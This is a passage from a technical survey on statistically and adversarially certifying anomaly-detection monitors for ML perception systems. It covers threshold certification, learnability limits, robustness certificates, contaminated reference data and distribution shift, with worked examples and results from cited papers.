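The bound holds only if the team fixes the threshold before looking at the test results. A team that tries 100 detectors, each at its own threshold, and reports only the one with the fewest alarms has probably picked one that had few alarms partly by chance.

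### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a method for choosing among many settings without losing the guarantee. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit α. If the threshold produces k false alarms on n normal inputs, the p-value for this hypothesis is the chance of k or fewer alarms at a true rate of exactly α. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. (It grades a threshold, whereas a conformal p-value grades an input.)

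Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 100 thresholds and δ = 5%, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0005. For a 1% limit and 1,000 inputs, a threshold meets that requirement only if it produces at most one alarm.

The fixed-sequence rule usually wastes less data. The engineers order the thresholds before seeing the test data, starting with the one most likely to be safe, which for false alarms is the highest. They test each threshold at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. In the same example, a threshold with four alarms has a p-value of 2.9% and passes, while one with five alarms has a p-value of 6.6% and fails. The engineers can use any threshold that passed, so they would normally take the lowest.

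The stopping rule makes a correction unnecessary. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true error rate is above the limit, only if the first unsafe threshold in the order passes, which happens with probability at most 5%. The argument also works for error rates that do not fall steadily as the threshold changes, such as the guarded model's error rate among accepted inputs.

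Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to certify a monitor and a classifier together on CIFAR-10 photographs. The monitor could raise false alarms on at most 5% of normal images. For the images it accepted, the classifier returned a set of possible labels, which had to include the right one at least 99% of the time. They calibrated on 8,000 images, aiming for 90% confidence that both limits held. The limits failed in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as intended.

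The monitor also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. The certificate does not cover this result, because the calibration set contained no unfamiliar images. The same anomaly score, ODIN, did much worse on unfamiliar photographs in Henriksson and colleagues' tests.

### Why normal data cannot certify the miss rate

Suppose two factories have the same normal temperature readings, and each uses a monitor that accepts any sensor reading between 10 °C and 30 °C. In the first factory, the only fault is a broken wire, which produces a reading of −273 °C, so the monitor catches every case and its miss rate is 0%. In the second, the only fault is a sensor that sticks at 20 °C, so the monitor misses every case.

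A method that uses only normal readings must give both factories the same bound on the miss rate. To be valid in the second factory, that bound must be 100%. Ten million more normal readings would not help, because they would be equally likely in either factory.

The argument applies to any monitor that accepts some inputs, since the unfit inputs could all be among them. Unfit inputs could even follow the same distribution as normal ones, in which case a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would miss 99% of them, whatever detector it used.

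Real anomalies are seldom so inconvenient, and learning theorists have asked what has to be true of them for detection to work. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, began this line of results and extended it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In their setting, an algorithm A receives n labelled normal examples S and picks a classifier h from a fixed collection H. The classifier must sort normal inputs into their classes and flag anomalous ones. Its risk R(h) is its average loss on a mixture of the two. Detection is learnable if

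$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0$$

for every permitted combination of normal data, anomalies and their proportions. The same sequence ε(n) has to work for all of them. In words, with enough normal examples the algorithm must do nearly as well as the best classifier in the collection, whichever anomalies turn up.

The answer depends on which combinations are possible:

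| What the theory permits | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Any normal data and any anomalies | No, unless all the classifiers flag the same inputs |
| No overlap between normal and anomalous inputs, with fully connected neural networks | Only if the number of possible inputs is finite |
| A finite number of possible normal distributions | Only if, for each one, a single classifier is nearly the best on the normal data and on every permitted kind of anomaly |

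When normal and anomalous inputs overlap, the right decision on a shared input depends on how common anomalies are, which can't be learned from normal examples alone. Even without overlap, an input unlike any in the training set could be an anomaly or a normal input that the sample happened to miss.

The guarantee for the finite case is no use to an engineer working with images. It takes hold once the training set has covered most of the possible images, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per colour can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ forms. The condition in the last row is more realistic, but it is an assumption about anomalies, so normal data cannot confirm it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. They prove similar limits for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold.

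Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that these results are more pessimistic than experience warrants. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the necessary sample size can vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. This may help explain why detectors often work, but it is less useful for certification, because engineers who do not know which case they face cannot tell when they have collected enough data.

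A bound on misses therefore requires a description of the anomalies. Engineers can supply this description by limiting how far an attacker may alter an input, by checking a fresh sample of the inputs the monitor accepts in use, or by collecting labelled anomalies in advance.

### PAC-Wrap and labelled anomalies

Li, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Wrap*, take the last of these routes. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the permitted error rate. Their method works with almost any existing detector:

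1. Labelled normal inputs give the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate within a limit ε.
2. Labelled anomalies give the highest threshold that keeps the miss rate within ε.
3. If the highest threshold for misses is at or above the lowest one for false alarms, any threshold between them meets both limits.
4. Otherwise, no single threshold can be certified for both. The monitor can abstain on the scores in between, or the engineers can relax ε and try again.

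Each limit uses the same binomial calculation as before. To set both limits at 5%, each with 95% confidence, the method needs at least 59 normal inputs and 59 anomalies. Both limits then hold together with at least 90% confidence, since each can fail up to 5% of the time.

Labelled anomalies are scarce, and a weak detector weakens the certificate. One test treated bald people in a collection of celebrity photographs as anomalies. The original detector missed 2.9% of them but raised false alarms on 45.6% of the other photographs. No single threshold could meet a 5% limit for both errors, so Li, Ji and colleagues relaxed the limit to 15%. The resulting threshold missed 12.1% and raised false alarms on 9.7%. On spacecraft telemetry, where some experiments had only 30 to 40 labelled anomalies, a single threshold could be certified only at limits of 40% or 50%.

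They also measured what a set-specific guarantee adds. Using handwritten digits, they drew 300 calibration sets and compared their method with a conformal one that controls only the average:

| | Conformal method | PAC-Wrap |
|---|---|---|
| Average false-alarm rate | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Average miss rate | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Calibration sets with a false-alarm rate above 5% | about 40% | under 3% |
| Calibration sets with a miss rate above 5% | about 56% | under 2% |
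| Inputs in the ambiguous zone | 22% | 35% |

Both methods had average error rates close to or below 5%, but the conformal method exceeded the limit for about half of the calibration sets. PAC-Wrap almost never did, though it left more inputs undecided.

The bound on misses covers only anomalies like the labelled ones. In a simulation, Li, Ji and colleagues moved the centre of the anomalies towards the normal data after calibration. The limits nearly held when it had moved 6% of the way, but could fail when it moved further. SMIRK's developers had labelled cylinders, so they could have certified a miss rate for cylinders in their simulator, but that certificate would not cover a fallen branch.

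### Frames, drives and people

At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 1,800 frames a minute, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means an average of 18 false alarms a minute. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that small risks add up like this when a system checks many inputs. The average is the same even if neighbouring frames are nearly identical, but the alarms would then come in bursts, and one strange shadow might cause all 18.

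Similarity between frames weakens the certificate more. Suppose a team records ten one-hour drives, or 1,080,000 frames, and the monitor raises no alarms. If the frames were independent, the zero-failure bound would be about 2.8 false alarms per million frames. But ten drives are only ten samples of the weather, the traffic and the state of the lens. If the team counts drives instead, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so up to 26% of drives could contain a false alarm. The data support only this weaker bound, provided that the drives are independent samples of future driving.

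Thinning the recording can reduce the dependence between time steps. For data from internet servers, Li, Ji and colleagues kept only the first 15 or 30 time steps of every 60, 120 or 240. Steps taken far apart may be nearly independent if the system's past state soon stops affecting it. But if they share a cause that lasts for the whole recording, such as a dirty lens, thinning within the recording won't help.

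The right unit to count depends on what will be new when the system is in use. SMIRK's training images showed just three pedestrian figures, each many times. A fourth figure, the construction worker, accounted for most of the monitor's extra misses. Even if three figures chosen at random all passed the monitor, the 95% upper bound on the share of figures it would reject would be 63%. More images of the same three figures would not lower that bound.

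### Thresholds from four or eight normal images

*How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) examines the choice of unit in factory inspection. A factory starting a new product may have only a few pictures of good items, but it needs a threshold straight away. Thai and Nguyen used two public image collections: MVTec, with 15 categories of product or material such as bottles and cables, and VisA, with 12 categories such as candles and circuit boards.

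The detector divides each picture into 1,369 patches and converts them to features with an existing vision network. It fits a flat surface to the features of the normal pictures and measures how far each patch of a new picture lies from that surface. The picture's anomaly score is the average distance of the farthest 1% of its patches.

The simplest way to set a threshold is to use the new product's own normal pictures. With k pictures, the detector fits the surface to all but one, scores the one left out, and repeats this for each picture. It then ranks new pictures against these k scores. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), which is 20% for four pictures and 11.1% for eight. With either number of pictures, a monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% or 10% can never raise an alarm, however damaged the product is. A report that left out the misses would show only that the monitor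 raised no false alarms.

At a target of 20%, the monitor can raise alarms. Thai and Nguyen kept the calibration pictures clean and altered the test pictures in four ways. The false-alarm rates, averaged over categories and five random choices of calibration pictures, were:

| Alteration | MVTec, 4 pictures | MVTec, 8 pictures | VisA, 4 pictures | VisA, 8 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.1% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
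| JPEG compression | 33.6% | 24.8% | 14.5% | 10.4% |
| Blur | 21.9% | 13.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | 21.4% | 13.3% | 14.6% | 9.8% |

With eight pictures, the highest available p-value below 20% was 11.1%, so that was the monitor's effective target, and all the MVTec results in that column exceeded it. The worst average overall was 34.1%, on noisy MVTec pictures. Half of the 15 categories in that average had rates of 21.5% or less, but a quarter had rates above about 48%.

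VisA stayed below 20% throughout. This protects the production line more than the customer, because the monitor with four calibration pictures missed about 42% of the defects in noisy VisA pictures, compared with 13% for MVTec.

Noise and JPEG compression raised the scores of normal MVTec pictures but hardly changed those of normal VisA pictures, which matches the difference between the collections. Categories whose scores rose more also tended to have larger increases in false alarms, partly because the alarms come from the same scores. Thai and Nguyen did not establish why the two collections reacted differently.

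The rate with four calibration pictures was already 21.2% on unaltered MVTec pictures. The procedure has no exact guarantee even on clean data, because it scores calibration pictures with a surface fitted to three pictures and new ones with a surface fitted to four.

### Evidence borrowed from other products

The factory could also borrow normal pictures from its other products. Thai and Nguyen tested this with a procedure that divides the other categories into three groups. The first provides reference scores, the second provides candidate thresholds, and the third is used to test them. For each threshold, the procedure calculates the false-alarm rate within each test category and treats it as one observation. It then computes an upper bound on the average rate across all categories, including those not yet seen.

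With n test categories and no false alarms in any of them, the best possible 95% upper bound on the average false-alarm rate is again 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Thai and Nguyen prove that no formula can give a smaller bound without further assumptions. Suppose a formula gave a smaller bound, u, after n categories without false alarms. Choose a rate q between u and 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and suppose that a share q of categories always cause false alarms and the rest never do. The average false-alarm rate is then q. The chance of drawing n categories without false alarms is (1 − q)ⁿ, which is more than 5%. The formula's bound is too low whenever this happens, so it fails more often than 95% confidence allows.

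Certifying a limit of 20%, 10% or 5% takes at least 14, 29 or 59 independent categories, respectively, given a perfect record and a single threshold fixed in advance. The procedure Thai and Nguyen used needs at least 60, 240 or 958 because it has to allow for several thresholds and targets and relies on a looser inequality.

Only three or four categories were available for testing. The researchers tried 960 configurations, which combined four pairings of source and target collections, four ways of selecting source pictures, four numbers of calibration pictures, three targets and five image conditions. Every configuration returned a threshold of zero. The lowest upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 95%, while the most lenient target was 20%. All the configurations had the same shortage of categories, so the failures were not independent. Dividing the categories differently would not have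 helped, because even the largest possible test group had only 13 categories.

This procedure applies the threshold to the p-value, so with a threshold of zero the monitor never raises an alarm. Thai and Nguyen call this "fail-closed" because it rules out false alarms. In a system like SMIRK, it would instead fail open, because the monitor would accept every input. A safety-critical system without a certified threshold needs a different default, such as using the fallback or leaving the guarded model switched off.

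When the researchers counted images instead of categories, the same datasets looked much larger, with 72 to 191 observations per test. The lowest upper bounds fell to between 3.9% and 4.8%, and the procedure found a usable threshold in 37% of cases within MVTec and 60% within VisA.

If the pictures are independent, counting them gives a bound on false alarms for new pictures from the same mixture of known products. A bound for a product that nobody has photographed yet requires counting categories instead. A factory with a fixed range of products can reasonably count pictures, but one that keeps adding products needs to count categories, because a hundred more pictures of bottles are almost no evidence about how the monitor will treat cables.

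A threshold without a certificate may still work well. Thai and Nguyen also pooled the other products' scores directly, with no test group and no bound. At a 5% target, the average false-alarm rate was 7.5% within MVTec and 6.0% within VisA. It was 2.8% when they used MVTec pictures to set thresholds for VisA products. An engineer might accept such results for a cosmetic inspection, where a few extra false alarms do little harm.

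A certificate based on 59 categories would still assume that the categories are random draws from all the products the factory might make, which is doubtful for a benchmark that researchers assembled. It would also bound only the average false-alarm rate over new products. A monitor that rejected every picture of one product in 20 and raised no false alarms on the others would satisfy a 5% limit. A statistical model of how products resemble one another could reduce the number of categories needed, but the certificate would then depend on that model being right.

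## Manipulated inputs and contaminated reference data

Statistical certificates assume that inputs are drawn at random. An attacker can try many versions of an unfit input and submit one that scores low enough for the monitor to accept. If one version in a million would pass, random damage will almost never produce it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The limit on false alarms still holds, because it concerns only normal inputs. The limit on misses can fail if engineers certified it with labelled anomalies, because the attacker's version is not a random draw from those anomalies.

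Very small changes to an input can defeat an anomaly score. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to be unsure about unfamiliar images. The anomaly score was in effect one minus the classifier's highest class probability. Its AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 0.973, but fell to 0.000 when the researchers changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 2.5 of 255 grey levels).

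### Bounding the score of every nearby input

A worst-case certificate replaces the assumption about chance with a limit on how far an attacker can change an input. For an anomalous input x, a threshold τ and a distance ε, it is a proof that

$$s(x')>\tau\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The distance is often the largest change to any one pixel, or the Euclidean distance between the two images. Trying attacks cannot prove this, since a better attack might succeed where the others failed.

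Interval bound propagation gives such a proof by tracking the lowest and highest value that each number in a network can take. Consider a one-layer detector with two inputs and the score max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5). The threshold is 0.5, and the input (0.6, 0.2) scores 1.1. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1:

1. x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
2. The weight on x₁ is positive and the weight on x₂ is negative, so the score is lowest when x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3.
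3. The lowest score is 1.0 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so no permitted change can prevent the alarm.

If the attacker can change each value by 0.2, the lowest score is 0.1 and there is no certificate. For a layer with weights W, offsets b and a non-decreasing function σ, such as max(0, z), the general rule is

$$\underline z=\sigma(W_+\underline x+W_-\overline x+b),\qquad \overline z=\sigma(W_+\overline x+W_-\underline x+b)$$

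where W₊ keeps only the positive weights, W₋ keeps only the negative ones, and lines below and above mark lower and upper bounds. The bounds from one layer become the inputs to the next.

With several layers, the bounds can be looser than necessary. If two units in a layer both equal x₁, their difference is always zero. But the method tracks only each unit's range, 0.5 to 0.7, so it bounds the difference between −0.2 and 0.2. A missing certificate therefore does not prove that an attack exists. Developers can reduce the problem by training the network to keep its bounds tight.

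### Certified detectors from 2019 to 2022

The early work responded to *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018), which showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always make high-confidence predictions on inputs far from their training data.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, added two simple density models to a classifier, one of the normal images and one of a broad collection of other images. Where the second density is much higher, the classifier's probabilities move towards equal shares for all classes, which means 10% confidence when there are ten classes. For each of 200 images of random noise, Meinke and Hein calculated the largest surrounding region in which confidence provably stays at or below 11%. The region's radius, measured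 with a distance similar to the Mahalanobis distance, varied from image to image.

On CIFAR-10, an attack found confident predictions in at least 90% of these regions for eight of the nine other methods tested. The new method's accuracy was 94.2%, versus 94.4% for an ordinary network. Flagging inputs on which the new method's confidence was below 11% would catch everything in the 200 regions and falsely flag about 5.3% of normal test photographs, but noise images are easy to tell from photographs.

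Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, extended certificates to realistic images by using interval bounds during training. Their networks had to be fairly shallow to keep the bounds tight, which limited accuracy. Meinke and colleagues removed this restriction in 2021 by splitting the work between an unrestricted classifier and a small certified network that estimates the probability r that an image is normal. With K classes, the combined confidence is at most

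$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,r_{\max}+\frac1K$$

where r_max is the highest value of r within the permitted distance. If K = 10 and r_max = 0.2, confidence cannot exceed 28%, whatever the classifier does.

Both groups reported a guaranteed AUROC, which assumes that every unfamiliar image gets the lowest anomaly score its bounds allow:

| Method | Normal images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy: ordinary network | Accuracy: certified detector | Unfamiliar images | Guaranteed AUROC |
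|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | Letters | 0.033 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | House numbers | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | CIFAR-100 | 0.973 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.423 |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.0% | 95.0% | CIFAR-100 | 0.461 |
| Meinke and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.4% | 77.2% | CIFAR-10 | 0.173 |

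Accuracy drops only slightly in every row, but the 2020 method's drop on CIFAR-10 looks small partly because the ordinary network it was compared with was also shallow. The guarantees are strong only for house numbers, which look very different from the unfamiliar photographs.

At a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, the 2021 detector missed 9.1% of unaltered house numbers and 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs. The certified upper limits on its miss rate for manipulated versions were 100% and 99.9%, so the certificate guaranteed almost nothing at that threshold. Actual attacks made the detector miss at least 98.7% of the images in each of four collections, so loose bounds do not explain the high limits. The small certified network on its own was guaranteed to catch about 15% of manipulated house numbers, but it missed 77% of the unaltered ones.

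### Certificates from added noise

In randomised smoothing, the monitor adds random noise to many copies of an input, scores each copy and uses a summary of the scores, such as the median. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how much the summary can change. This method does not require following bounds through a network.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, use this method for anomaly detectors that read sensor data. Let the noise have standard deviation σ, and let an attacker move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. The median score after the attack is then at least as high as this percentile of the scores before it:

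$$\underline p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac r\sigma\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If r is half of σ, this is the 31st percentile. So if 69% of the noisy copies would score above the threshold, the median stays above it for every input within r. The monitor can only estimate the percentile from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, 99.9% in these experiments.

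Euclidean distance suits time series poorly. If the spike in the readings 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 comes one step later, the Euclidean distance between the two series is about 7.1, although little has changed. Dynamic time warping stretches the series to line them up before measuring the distance, which in this case is zero. Liu and colleagues convert the Euclidean certificate into one for this distance. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, up to 18.7% better than those of earlier certified models under attacks that exploit timing.

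The conversion adds up how much each reading differs from its neighbours within the permitted time shift, and gives a certified radius of zero unless r exceeds the total. For the series with the spike and a shift of one step, r would have to exceed 8.7. A signal with sharp spikes therefore needs a lot of noise, and noise can hide anomalies. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) calls this a major limitation of smoothing, although its detector had a certified AUROC of 0.982 on one set of product images for Euclidean changes of up to 0.2. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds a denoising model to improve certified detection.

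A deployed monitor sees only the manipulated input, not the original. It can still catch every permitted manipulation by raising an alarm whenever some input within ε would have scored above the threshold. In the one-layer example, a change of 0.1 per value moves the score by at most 0.5. A monitor with a threshold of 2 would therefore have to raise alarms at scores of 1.5 and above, and normal inputs that score between 1.5 and 2 would become false alarms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) similarly presents a method that provably refuses every manipulated input within a Euclidean limit but also refuses some clean ones. An earlier method by Shumailov and colleagues instead guarantees that every input it flags is manipulated, but it misses some manipulated inputs.

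### Changes that a certificate does not cover

A certificate for changes of 0.01 per pixel does not cover a change of 0.02. It also excludes many ordinary physical changes. A sticker on a road sign alters few pixels, but by far more than 0.01, and a slight turn of the camera can change almost every pixel along an edge. Smoothing certificates have the same gap, since they cover what *Position* (2025) calls additive perturbations, meaning numbers added to the input. An engineer could certify a range of camera angles instead, but would first need a mathematical description of how the angle changes the image.

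A certificate also does not help with unfit inputs that the detector already accepts. SMIRK's autoencoder could confuse a nearby cylinder with a pedestrian without any tampering. Even if anomalous inputs provably stay above the threshold, an attacker may still be able to push normal inputs over it. In SMIRK, this attack could stop the car from braking for a real pedestrian. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left this attack out, while Liu and colleagues certify against attacks in both directions.

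### Anomalies hidden in the reference set

Reference data can mislead a monitor even without an attack. Engineers who collect 1,000 supposedly normal inputs from a working system may include some anomalies. Suppose 20 of the inputs are anomalies, a contamination rate of 2%, and the detector scores every anomaly above every normal input.

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the engineers set the threshold at the 990th of the 1,000 scores in ascending order. With clean data, this would be the score of a normal input, and the monitor would catch every anomaly. In the contaminated data, the 20 highest scores belong to anomalies, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest anomaly score. A new anomaly of the same kind scores at or below it with probability 10/21. The monitor therefore misses about 48% of these anomalies but almost never raises a false alarm, so its records would make it look reliable.

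At a 5% target, the threshold is the 950th score, which still belongs to a normal input. The false-alarm rate falls to about 3.1% (30 of 980), but the monitor misses none of these anomalies. Contamination does the most harm when it exceeds the target false-alarm rate.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a general version of this result. With n₀ normal inputs and n₁ anomalies in the reference set, the chance that a normal input gets a conformal p-value of α or less is at most

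$$\alpha-\frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,(1-\alpha-F)$$

where F is the expected share of the hidden anomalies that score at or below the threshold. In the 5% example, F is zero and the formula gives 3.1%. The false-alarm limit holds whenever F is below 1 − α, which is usual if the detector is reasonably accurate and nobody has chosen the anomalies to defeat it. If all 20 anomalies scored low instead, F would be 1 and the limit would rise only to 5.1%.

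### Cleaning the reference set with 50 labels

Engineers can reduce missed anomalies by deleting the highest reference scores, but some of those scores belong to normal inputs. If they delete the top 2% from a set that contained no anomalies, a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1% will give about 3%.

Bashari and colleagues propose having a person check the highest-scoring inputs and deleting only the confirmed anomalies. They tested this with CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal data, six collections of anomalies, and Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector. The target was a 1% false-alarm rate. Detection is relative to leaving the reference set as it was:

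| Treatment of the reference set | False alarms, 1% contaminated | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Detection, 1% contaminated | Detection, 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete the top scores unchecked | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| Check the top 50 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |
| Check 50 at random and keep only the normal ones | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
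| Remove every anomaly (an ideal) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |

Deleting the top scores without checking them catches the most anomalies, but only because it exceeds the false-alarm limit. Checking the top 50 recovers nearly all of the lost detection. Checking 50 inputs at random is useless at this target because 50 are too few to give a p-value as low as 1%.

The proof that this cleaning approximately preserves the false-alarm limit requires the number of checked inputs to be at most α(n + 1), where α is the target false-alarm rate and n is the size of the reference set. At a 1% target, checking 50 inputs requires a reference set of at least 4,999. On one dataset of space shuttle readings, the limit also held when the researchers checked more inputs than the proof allows. The method still relies on the detector to rank the anomalies near the top, and contaminated training data make the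 detector worse at this.

### Detectors that contaminate their own reference data

Some detectors continually add new inputs to their stored examples, using their own classifications as labels. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies what happens when those labels are wrong. A detector that stores suspected anomalies may receive none for a long time and store the most unusual normal inputs instead. Similar normal inputs then get higher anomaly scores, so the detector stores more of them.

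Let ρ be the share of stored examples that are wrong, and let the chance that the next one is wrong be a + bρ. If b is below 1, the share settles at

$$\rho^*=\frac{a}{1-b}$$

With a = 4.5%, it settles at 9% when b = 0.5 and at 90% when b = 0.95. Balachandran measured values of b just below 1. When anomalies were uncommon and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "anomalies" were normal inputs, and the AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. For detectors that stored supposedly normal inputs, it fell by only 0.026.

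The proposed fix compares each candidate with a fixed set of normal inputs. The detector stores only candidates with an e-value of at least 10, which kept the share of wrong examples at or below 11.1%. This prevented the collapse, but the updated detector performed no better at detection than one that never changed. On this evidence, the stored examples should stay fixed unless normal conditions change.

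Without labels, though, a monitor may be unable to tell changed conditions from contamination. For example, 1,000 new inputs might include 50 anomalies that look exactly like the most unusual 10% of normal inputs. The 950 normal inputs include 95 of these unusual ones, so 145 inputs look alike. The same data could come from a system whose normal inputs have become more varied, with no anomalies at all. All 1,000 inputs would then be normal, and to keep false alarms at 10%, the monitor could flag only 100 of the 145. Because it must treat both cases the same way, on average it can catch at most 100/145, or 69%, of the real anomalies. Balachandran proves that no method without labels can avoid this limit.

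## How distribution shift invalidates a threshold

A threshold can also become unreliable when there is no attacker and the reference set is clean. As cameras age, cars cross borders and winter arrives, normal inputs stop resembling the ones engineers used to set the threshold. The threshold stays the same, but its false-alarm and miss rates change.

### Changes in the inputs, the classes and the risk

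In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the correct output for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues list a degrading sensor mounting as one cause. As the mounting loosens, the camera vibrates and its images blur, but the correct label for a pedestrian in those images is still "pedestrian".

In a semantic shift, the classes themselves change, usually because something new appears. For example, a traffic classifier trained before electric scooters reached a city has no class for them.

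The relation between score and risk can also change while the inputs look the same. Suppose a thermostat holds a tank's temperature reading at 60 °C, and the sensor drifts until it reads 15 °C too low. The readings and their anomaly scores stay the same, but the tank is now at 75 °C. Hodge and colleagues' closest term for this is concept shift, in which p(x) stays the same but the correct label for x changes.

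### The same threshold after a shift up or down

Suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow a standard normal distribution and that the threshold is 2.326, which gives 1% false alarms. A hazard produces scores centred on 3, with the same spread, so the monitor catches 75% of cases. A change in conditions then moves every score up or down by 1. For 100,000 inputs, 100 of which are hazards, the results are:

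| | Scores 1 lower | No shift | Scores 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.04% | 1% | 9.2% |
| Share of hazards caught | 37% | 75% | 95% |
| False alarms | 44 | 999 | about 9,200 |
| Hazards missed | 63 | 25 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 46% | 7% | 1% |

The upward shift is a nuisance, but everyone will notice it. The downward shift is more dangerous because it makes the monitor look better. Alarms fall from about 1,070 to about 80, and nearly half are now correct, but the monitor misses two and a half times as many hazards. Haze could lower an autoencoder's anomaly scores in this way, because a lower-contrast image has less detail to reconstruct.

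### How far the false-alarm rate can move

Let P be the old distribution of normal scores and Q the new one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of scores A:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\frac12\int|p(s)-q(s)|\,ds$$

The scores above a threshold τ are one such set, so the difference for that set cannot exceed the largest difference:

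$$|\mathrm{FAR}_Q(\tau)-\mathrm{FAR}_P(\tau)|\le D_{TV}(P,Q)$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) gives the corresponding argument for conformal thresholds, where the rate is an average over reference sets.

In the example, a shift of 1 in either direction gives a distance of 2Φ(1/2) − 1 = 0.383, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. After the upward shift, the bound allows a false-alarm rate of up to 39.3%, but the true rate is 9.2%. The bound is exact for a threshold of 0.5, where the same shift raises the rate from 30.9% to 69.1%. The same argument applies to the hazard's scores. At the original threshold, the downward shift reduces the share of hazards caught by 37.8 percentage points, almost the full 38.3 that the bound allows.

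For low false-alarm rates, the bound is often too loose to be useful. At a distance of 0.01, it allows a 1% rate to double. An upward shift of 0.025 standard deviations produces that distance but raises the true rate only to 1.07%.

A tighter bound uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which SafeML applies to batches. This distance is enough because, as *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) explains, the change at a threshold is the gap between the two cumulative curves at that point. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives a similar bound for finite calibration sets and notes that it is generally tighter. The total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances are equal in the Gaussian example, but they can differ greatly. If a software update rounds every score to two decimal places, the total variation distance is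 1, its maximum, because the old scores almost never took those exact values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is only about 0.002, so the false-alarm rate can change by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

Shift also breaks the proof behind conformal p-values, which needs the new score to be equally likely to take any rank. In *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2025), a theorem gives the exact deviation. Suppose three reference scores and one new score have the values −1, 0, 1 and 2, in an unknown order. Without a shift, each value has a 25% chance of being the new one. After the upward shift, each value's chance is proportional to q(s)/p(s), which here is proportional to eˢ. The chance that the new score is the 2 is then

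$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{-1}+e^{0}+e^{1}+e^{2}}\approx 64\%$$

A normal input would therefore get the smallest possible p-value, 0.25, 64% of the time.

### Why engineers seldom know the distance in advance

Calculating either distance requires scores from the new conditions, which engineers usually lack when they set the threshold. Even after the change, total variation is hard to estimate. Two samples of continuous scores share almost no exact values, so comparing them directly gives a distance of 1 whether or not anything has changed. Correia and Louizos call the estimate impractical without the two densities and instead use distances that are easy to compute from samples. These mainly bound the average change over all possible target rates. For the upward shift in the example, that average is 26 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate at the 1% threshold changes by 8.2 points.

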